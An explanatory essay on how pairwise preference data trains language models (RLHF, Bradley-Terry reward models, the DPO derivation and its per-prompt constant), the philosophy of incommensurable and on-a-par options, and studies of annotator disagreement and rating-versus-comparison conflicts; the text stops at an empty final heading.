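# Joint preference optimisation and the comparison of unlike model responses

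## How pairwise comparisons train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further until it behaves like an assistant. In much of this further training, an annotator (a person, or another model standing in for one) picks the better of two responses. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

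A judgement that one response is better than another is easy to interpret when both attempt the same thing and one does it better, but harder when the responses are unlike, meaning that they answer different instructions or are good in different respects. Annotators routinely meet unlike responses without anyone planning it, and one training method, joint preference optimisation (JPO), deliberately collects comparisons across different instructions. How useful those judgements are depends on how training uses them.

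*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of a language model into three parts. Instruction tuning has the model imitate example answers, which teaches it to answer a question and stop. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes tone, style and other qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. The third, newer part rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Comparisons are therefore used mainly where no answer key exists.

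### Collecting a preference pair

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses to it, and marks one as better. This record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" one. Developers collect judgements this way partly because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer.

The label "chosen" means only that a rater preferred one response to the other; as Lambert points out, both may be wrong, or both right. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. But the developers reduced these ratings to binary labels before training, as others do, so the training data doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak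 ones.

The classic example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, a contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That is respectable for a task with no right answer, but it means that a different contractor would have reversed roughly one label in four.

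Most popular open datasets for this kind of training now use a strong model as the judge instead of a person. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took every chosen response from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and every rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B), so the label records only which model wrote the response.

In all of these cases the two responses answer the same prompt, so each judgement is a same-prompt comparison. A cross-prompt comparison is between responses to different prompts.

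### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet something a training algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have also used to rate sports teams from their match results. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

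P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same result as scores of 103 and 102.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about responses and annotators that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value given its prompt. Each annotator perceives each value with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula follows exactly. On this account, disagreement between annotators is scatter around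 true values that they are all trying to judge.

A reward model is a network that produces the scores. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

When the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the lower-scoring one. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores and eventually reverses it. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who trained them about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

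Rating responses differs from rating sports teams because a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. A single result is not enough to estimate a response's score, so the reward model has to infer the score from features of the text, using what it has learned from thousands of other pairs.

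Once the reward model is trained, RLHF uses it to train the language model itself, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy would start to produce text that the reward model scores unreliably, or repeat a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT was trained this way, and contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

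### Dropping the separate reward model

RLHF is laborious, since the developer has to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. One term drops out during the derivation of DPO, and the rest of the subject depends on that term.

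Start with what RLHF tries to achieve on a single prompt x. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π / π_ref). It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the number β sets how heavily that movement counts.

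**Step 1: find the best policy.** Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, namely the average under π of

log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled.

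Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. If β is 1, Z(x) is about 1.86 and the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73. If β is 0.5, the penalty is weaker and that probability rises to 0.88.

**Step 2: solve for the reward.** For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

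r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward is the sum of two terms. The first is a scaled log-probability ratio, which measures how much more likely the response is under the trained policy than under the reference. The second, β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt x, so it is the same for every response y. In the toy case, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding log Z(x), which is 0.62, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

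**Step 3: put this into the Bradley-Terry formula.** The formula needs only the difference between two rewards. When both responses answer the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log [π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

The right-hand side now contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The developer replaces π_r with the policy in training and adjusts that policy to make the recorded choices probable, just as one would fit a reward model. The log-ratio serves as an implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

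Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is stronger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Lambert notes that because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with the standard algorithm. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO, but adds that methods that generate new responses during training may be able to achieve better results. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, observe that DPO avoids relying on a separate reward model to generalise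 to new text, but still assumes, as RLHF does, that choices between pairs can be converted into a score for each response.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

The cancellation in Step 3 makes DPO practical, but it also means that same-prompt comparisons leave out exactly the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Suppose we add such a quantity, f(x), to any reward function, giving 10 extra points to every response to one prompt and taking 3 points from every response to another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the new function predicts the same preferences, because the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt don't change. They also prove that it leads to the same best policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt equally, and rescaling by Z(x) removes it. The same limit applies to explicit reward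 models. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rely on the same fact for rankings of several responses.

Suppose we add a second prompt to the toy case, again with two equally likely responses, but with rewards of 11 and 10. The better response still wins 73% of the time, the best policy is the same, and the log-ratios are still 0.38 and −0.62. The ten extra points change only Z(x), so nobody could recover them from the trained model or from any amount of preference data.

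Same-prompt comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and they don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. This is harmless in ordinary training, because a deployed model has to choose among responses to the prompt it is given, and the constant doesn't affect that choice. It matters when someone wants to compare responses to different prompts on one scale.

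A reward model gives a score to any prompt and response, and the scores look comparable across prompts. Developers also shift them by convention. Ouyang and colleagues added a single bias to their reward model so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero, which moves all the scores together and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Other teams have normalised the scores to average zero for every prompt, which treats the typical response to each prompt as equally good. DPO's implicit reward also depends on a convention, since it is the version of the reward for which Z(x) equals one. Beyond such conventions, any relation between scores on different prompts comes from how the network happens to generalise.

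The Bradley-Terry formula does not require the two responses to share a prompt. Sun and colleagues describe same-prompt pairing as common practice and see no inherent advantage in it for fitting a reward model. In DPO, however, a pair with two different prompts leaves β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) in the formula, and neither term can be computed.

### Two pairs of unlike responses

One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose one response gives five sensible ideas, while the other asks whether the trouble is boredom, overwork or a bad manager, and offers to tailor its advice to the reply. The list is useful immediately, but the question may lead to much better advice, though it requires another turn from the user. An annotator whose rating scale has no midpoint has to pick one, and the choice is recorded in the same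 form as a choice between a good list and a sloppy one. If 73% of annotators favour the list, the reward model learns a reward gap of 1 between the two responses, but nothing about why the other 27% disagreed.

Another sample prompt asks for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach. A response to that prompt and the list of career ideas attempt different tasks, and the constants for the two prompts can vary independently, so same-prompt comparisons cannot determine which response is better, however many are collected. Most people would readily rank a garbled bear story below a useful list, but if the story were charming, it would be far less clear what they were ranking.

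## What it means for two responses to differ in kind

Anyone deciding whether a charming bear story is better than a useful list of career ideas has to decide first in what respect to compare them. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this respect the covering consideration. In her view, one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, she notes that cheese tastes better than chalk, even though the two are a proverbial mismatch.

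The consideration also has to apply to both items. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang gives the example of comparing fried eggs with the number four for tastiness. The number four can't have a taste, so the question has no answer. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and doesn't think they matter much, because a real choice comes with a consideration that covers both options. But an annotation task may ask for "the better response" without specifying a consideration, which leaves each annotator to choose one.

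Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have just been diagnosed with a serious illness and asks what to expect. Reply A is complete and blunt. It gives the likely course of the illness, the survival figures and all the treatments in flat sentences. Reply B is gentle and incomplete. It acknowledges the shock, explains what the next appointment is for and offers to say more later, but it gives no survival figures and mentions only the main treatment. It is easy to judge that A is more complete and B is gentler, but hard to judge which reply helps this person more.

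A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, recommends telling annotators which consideration to judge by, for instance by asking them which response they prefer "with respect to benefiting humanity". That would stop one annotator from judging completeness while another judges tone. It wouldn't make A and B much easier to rank, since completeness and gentleness both contribute to that benefit.

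### Five reasons to press "no preference"

Now give the annotator a button marked "no preference". Someone who has read both replies carefully, and is judging how much each one helps, might press it in any of these situations:

| Situation | What is true of the two replies |
|---|---|
| Equality | They help exactly as much as each other. |
| Uncertainty | One may well help more, but the annotator can't tell which. |
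| No common unit | No unit measures the help that each one gives, though one may still help more. |
| Incomparability | No relation of better, worse, equal or any other kind holds between them. |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. |

A developer who reads the click as a tie assumes the two replies are equally good. If they are, choosing between them at random loses nothing. If the annotator was just uncertain, more information, such as a line in which the person asks for the figures, might produce a clear preference.

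Two replies can be comparable even if no single scale measures both facts and kindness, though people often conclude otherwise. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, compares achieving a lifetime's goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, yet it is hard to believe in a unit of well-being by which it is 6.4 times better than the meal. Similarly, a reply with every fact and one brusque phrase is better than a reply with nothing but sympathy. If two things are incomparable, however, they can't share a unit, because measuring both would be a way of comparing them.

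Chang calls two items "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them. "A is better than B" is positive because it describes how the two stand to each other, whereas "A is not better than B" only rules out one possibility. Most philosophers have assumed that better, worse and equally good are the only basic positive relations, so any pair to which none of them applies must be incomparable. Chang thinks there is a fourth, which she calls parity.

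She explains parity by asking whether a difference in value has a size and whether it has a direction. When one thing is better than another, the difference has a size and favours the better one. When two things are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but still favours neither. According to *Hard Choices*, this can happen when two things have very different qualities but similar overall value, like two essays that both deserve a B for different reasons.

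Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, summarise Chang's argument that such pairs are comparable. Chang pairs a poet with a series of gradually worse novelists, but the same reasoning applies to the two replies. If we remove the information from B one sentence at a time until only sympathy remains, what is left is plainly worse than A, and so comparable with it. We can then put the sentences back one at a time. If a small change along one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and the full version of B must be comparable too. Several philosophers dispute this argument, and its key premise does look like the claim that one grain of sand can't turn a non-heap into a heap, which leads to absurdity after enough repetitions.

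The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that "incommensurable" has many interpretations. Bernard Williams distinguished four and James Griffin five. Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang reserves "incommensurable" for things without a common unit, which is closer to the word's origin in Greek geometry. Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" for all cases in which neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. This broad sense is the most convenient for discussing preference labels, because it leaves open whether parity exists, and Chang's narrower sense can be expressed as "no common unit". "Incomparable" also has a weaker meaning in the mathematics of orderings, where it applies to any pair that a rule leaves unordered. An annotator's "incomparable" label can only have this weaker meaning, since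 the annotator has left the pair unordered without proving that no relation holds.

### The small improvement test

Philosophers have a test for telling incommensurable options from equal ones. Improve one of them slightly and see whether it pulls ahead. Let A+ be reply A with one more useful fact, a sentence telling the person how to get a second opinion. With "better" meaning "more helpful to this person", the argument goes:

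1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equal to B.

Step 4 relies on the principle that if A and B were equally good, B could replace A in any comparison. Replacing A with B in premise 2 would then give "A+ is better than B", which contradicts premise 3.

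Premise 1 is the annotator's original judgement, made after a proper reading of both replies. Premise 2 needs an improvement that is real and relevant. Chang compares apple pie with lemon sorbet, and improves the pie with a dollop of whipped cream. If one dollop is too little to notice, she adds a second and a pinch of cinnamon until the pie definitely tastes better. She also requires the improvement to bear on the covering consideration, here taste. Offering a dollar with the pie would make the package more attractive but the pie no tastier, so it would show nothing about how the two desserts compare in taste.

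The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If A and B are hard to choose between because one is cold and the other leaves too much out, adding a line about second opinions doesn't remove that difficulty, and many people would be as torn as before. Chang cites work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggests that people do make judgements of this pattern. The test can rule out equality but can't establish it. If the extra sentence did make A+ better than B, A and B might still have been on a par, with A so close to being better that one more fact was enough.

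The conclusion also does not distinguish parity from incomparability. Raz took the pattern as the mark of incommensurability, by which he meant incomparability, while Chang uses the same premises in arguing for parity.

### Ignorance and vagueness

The simplest objection to the test is that one reply is better and the annotator doesn't know which. Premises 1 and 3 would then seem true only because the annotator can't see small differences in quality between very different replies.

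*Hard Choices* gives two answers to this. The first is that people sometimes have authority over the comparison. Nobody else can correct you about whether the pie or the sorbet tastes better to you right now, and you can find that neither does, even after the whipped cream is added. The second is that choosing requires practical certainty rather than knowledge. You might not go back to check the kitchen lights because you're certain enough that you switched them off, though you could be wrong. You can likewise be certain enough that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, although higher stakes require more confidence.

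The appeal to authority works better for desserts than for data annotation, because the annotator isn't the person with the diagnosis and doesn't know whether that person wants the survival figures tonight. Much of the "no preference" about A and B may therefore be uncertainty. It probably isn't all uncertainty, because the choice can stay hard even after the annotator gets the missing information. The person might reply that they want to know everything and are terrified of hearing it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes a similar point about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre in wartime France, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, he would not have known how to weigh one against the other. Wang acknowledges that a minority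 of philosophers still hold that all such choices are hard only because of ignorance.

A subtler objection is that "more helpful" may be vague. Some colours are neither clearly red nor clearly not red, and looking harder doesn't help, because the word "red" has no sharp boundary. John Broome defends this view of incommensurable options in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume. He assumes that a vague word stands for a package of sharp meanings, and that a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every one of them. One sharp meaning of "more helpful" gives great weight to missing facts and makes A better, while another gives great weight to bluntness and makes B better. So neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is definitely true, but premise 1, that neither is better, isn't definitely true either. On grounds of this kind, Espinoza's *The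 small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the test can't tell incomparability from vagueness, and Gustafsson (2013) concludes that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate.

Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for parity or incomparability. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if A is definitely not better than B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B has the advantage and so is definitely better. If a series of replies improves gradually from plainly worse than A to plainly better, some in the middle might definitely be neither better nor worse than A, nor equal to it. The upper edge of that middle zone would be blurred, so just above it would be replies that are definitely not worse than A and are borderline cases of being better. By the principle, these replies are definitely better than A, which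 contradicts their being borderline. Broome concluded that no such middle zone exists.

Chang replies that the principle seems plausible because we think of weighing scales, where the slightest excess tips the beam, but that it is plausible only for things that share a unit. Luke Elson produced a counterexample, which Broome retells. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore makes France definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.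 In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson concludes that the principle is "either false or empty", since it yields a contradiction wherever there are borderline cases.

Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. He now puts more weight on gradation. As we move through colours that are neither definitely redder nor definitely less red than a given orange, they seem to compare better and better with it in redness. Vagueness explains this easily, because the later colours count as redder than the orange on a growing share of the precise meanings of "redder", but if all these colours are definitely neither redder nor less red, it is harder to say what is increasing. Broome doesn't claim that these formal arguments are conclusive, and he adds another argument based on the connection between what is better and what we ought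 to do.

Chang objects that the vagueness view makes hard choices too easy. If it is merely indeterminate what you should do, you may decide arbitrarily, and she doesn't believe a coin toss is an appropriate way to choose a career. The same question arises when choosing which response a frightened patient reads, and your answer is a fair indication of which side of the debate you favour.

The dispute matters less for labelling data than it does in philosophy. A tie is the wrong label for A and B whether the right account of them is parity, incomparability or vagueness. Ignorance is different in practice, because more information about the person could remove it.

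### Completeness, transitivity and Pareto dominance

Standard decision theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Incommensurable options violate this assumption, though a defender of the vagueness view can keep it by holding that it is true on every precise meaning of "better". Transitivity is the separate assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

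"Not worse than" is not transitive here, although the two replies cause no problem for the transitivity of "better". A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A+, but A is worse than A+ because it lacks a useful fact that A+ contains. Treating "no preference" as a tie therefore leads to a contradiction, since if A ties with B and B ties with A+, then A must also tie with A+.

Pareto dominance ranks some pairs of responses without weighing one quality against another. One response dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A+ dominates A, provided the extra sentence doesn't make the reply harsher. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more complete and B is gentler.

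Wang gives two reasons not to treat every pair that dominance leaves unordered as incommensurable. First, one option may be obviously better. Preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, since it is worse with respect to cake, but nobody finds that choice hard. Second, dominance doesn't distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Suppose two shoppers are each choosing between a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a basket of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither basket dominates the other for either shopper. Yet one shopper may be exactly indifferent, so that an extra apple would settle the choice, while the other may have no preference even after the extra apple.

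Wang also argues that choices alone can't reveal incommensurability. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it from the start, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and deliberated until they formed a preference. The claim is convincing for a single choice, but a series of choices can show more. An annotator who is indifferent between A and B should always pick A+ over B, so repeatedly picking B would be evidence against equality. Leonard Savage used related comparisons in 1954 as a behavioural test of preference and indifference. Even with a long series, it would be hard to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty, since an unsure annotator might choose in the same way.

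Parity also explains why dominance requires a reply to be "at least as good in every respect", which is stronger than "not worse in any respect". Suppose two replies are on a par in tone, one warm and the other calm, and the calm one contains an extra fact. The calm reply isn't worse in any respect and is better in one, but it doesn't follow that it is better overall, as *Hard Choices* points out about careers and salaries.

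### When it is permissible to prefer either

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give a positive account of incommensurability, whereas the usual definition only lists the relations that fail to hold between two options. They start from the permissible preference orderings, meaning all those a person could fittingly hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If the permissible orderings disagree, the options are incommensurable. In the central case, a person may permissibly prefer either option, which is how some philosophers define parity.

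Disagreement typically arises because the options do well on different criteria and nothing fixes the exchange rate between the criteria. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reply A scores 9 for completeness and 3 for gentleness, and reply B scores 4 and 8. If completeness has weight w and gentleness has weight 1 − w, then

value of A = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

value of B = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

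A ranks higher than B when w is above 0.5, and lower when w is below 0.5. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, then either preference is permissible.

We can now explain the small improvement test. If the extra fact raises A's completeness to 9.5, A+ beats A at every permissible weight, so it is better than A. But it beats B only when w is above about 0.48, so it isn't better than B. A larger change, such as also softening the tone enough to raise gentleness to 5, would make A+ beat B at every permissible weight.

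The account also allows for degrees. With 21 permissible weights (0.40, 0.41 and so on up to 0.60), A beats B at 10 of them, loses at 10 and ties at one, while A+ beats B at 13. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when nearly all the permissible orderings favour it. In their example, it is very hard to rank Einstein's genius against Bach's, arguably easier against Chopin's and easier still against Schumann's, and the answer is obvious for Salieri's. "Better" stays transitive on this account, because each permissible ordering is transitive and all of them must agree, but "almost better" is not transitive. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the idea of degrees a step forward, though they dispute what it achieves in population ethics.

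Permissible orderings also change what disagreement between annotators means. If it is permissible to prefer either A or B, two annotators can choose opposite replies without either being mistaken. Their disagreement need not be scatter around a true value, as it is in Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. Wang draws on the account to propose AI agents that consult several reward models with different weights, while Chang favours leaving hard choices to people.

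The hard part is deciding which orderings are permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz define them as those that are not unfitting, which leaves the range of acceptable weights to ethical judgement. If we decided that completeness should always get slightly more weight for someone facing a serious illness, and narrowed the range to 0.52–0.60, the same scores would make A simply better than B.

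## Why choices between unlike responses are weak evidence

In Wang's holiday example, a traveller's booking for Lisbon may reflect a settled preference, an arbitrary pick or a preference formed while deliberating. The booking looks the same in each case, but the predictions differ. The traveller with a settled preference will probably choose Lisbon again, while the one who picked arbitrarily could easily go to Barcelona next time. The traveller who deliberated may now keep choosing Lisbon, but might have come to prefer Barcelona after reading one more article about it.

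A preference pair has the same ambiguity. If an annotator marks the list of career ideas as better than the clarifying question, the label doesn't show whether the annotator preferred the list before having to choose. Wang concludes that training on human preferences is reliable only if people have a preference between any two options. Wang also points out that when a model gives two options equal probability, the cause may equally be uncertainty, equality or incommensurability. An even split among annotators is no easier to interpret, so asking more of them about the same pair doesn't remove the ambiguity.

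How much this matters depends on how many pairs in a real dataset are like the Lisbon and Barcelona pair. Annotation forms don't usually record this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of whether annotators agree with one another, and whether they give the same answer when they are asked again or when the question changes.

### Where annotators disagree

When several people judge the same pair of responses, developers usually keep only the majority label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared the responses in each pair and recorded a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated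 a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

One study called a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

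The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons people disagreed into ten kinds. A pair can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
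| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Whether safety called for a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

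The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore rough, but mistakes clearly account for a minority of the disagreement. In many of the contested pairs, the responses are plainly unlike. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response introduced itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt, so the two followed different interpretations of the same instruction.

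The study shows that for a large share of pairs, the annotators have no common ordering that a majority label could recover. Their disagreement doesn't show that any one annotator found the choice hard. One may always prefer 53 words of advice on gold and silver necklaces, while another may always prefer 356 words.

Reward models mostly fail to capture disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, placed the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs, and it widened to 1.34 when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

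The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores signals that the pair is contested. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each response detected contested pairs better, though still weakly, scoring 0.58 to 0.65. They predicted individual preferences about as well as the ordinary models.

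Language models used as judges behave in much the same way. With a popular judging prompt, the model named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the model favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, it gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked what the user meant an average of 6.94. A model trained to ask the career-advice user what was wrong would score lower for it, although people disagree about whether asking is better.

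*Diverging Preferences* looked at disagreement within fixed groups of annotators, but the choice of group matters too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree substantially on individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this. Disagreement is not confined to untrained crowdworkers either, since *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats it as part of how experts judge subjective quality. Other papers address what to do with the labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several interpretations are valid, the aggregation method determines which of them the model learns from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release every annotator's label, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains model judges to predict the whole distribution of human opinion instead of a single winner.

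### Ratings and choices of the same responses

If annotators had settled views about which response was better, they should express much the same preferences whether they rated responses or compared them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with crowdworkers and responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen workers rated responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

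Across 500 pairs, the two methods gave different verdicts 59.4% of the time. In most of these mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Both methods picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they picked opposite winners in 14.2%, so they disagreed in about a third of the pairs where both were decisive. Their verdicts matched in 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of wins and ties.

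Some of the conflict between ratings and choices is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers did each job. Even when workers used the same pairwise form, one worker's answer matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side said "equal". But disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-3.5 did both jobs, its ratings conflicted with its choices in 58% of 42,000 comparisons, with opposite winners in about 9%.

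The conflicts were concentrated in pairs with close ratings. The workers' explanations suggest that the form of the question changed what they paid attention to. In one case, workers comparing two responses liked one for being dense and found the other dull, while workers who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

The form of feedback used in evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results in pairs against a stronger OpenAI model, the unassisted model won 33.9% of the time, the version guided by ratings 39.2% and the version guided by choices 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the version guided by choices lost its advantage,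 gaining 4.3 points compared with 5 for the version guided by ratings.

Pairwise comparison can still be a good method. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more closely in their comparisons, scoring 0.795 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, against 0.697 for ratings. But the conditions were favourable, because experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings, and always on a stated quality such as composition or brush technique. Zhao and colleagues point out that such comparisons rank paintings within each category but don't show how one category compares with another.

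### Answers without a preference behind them

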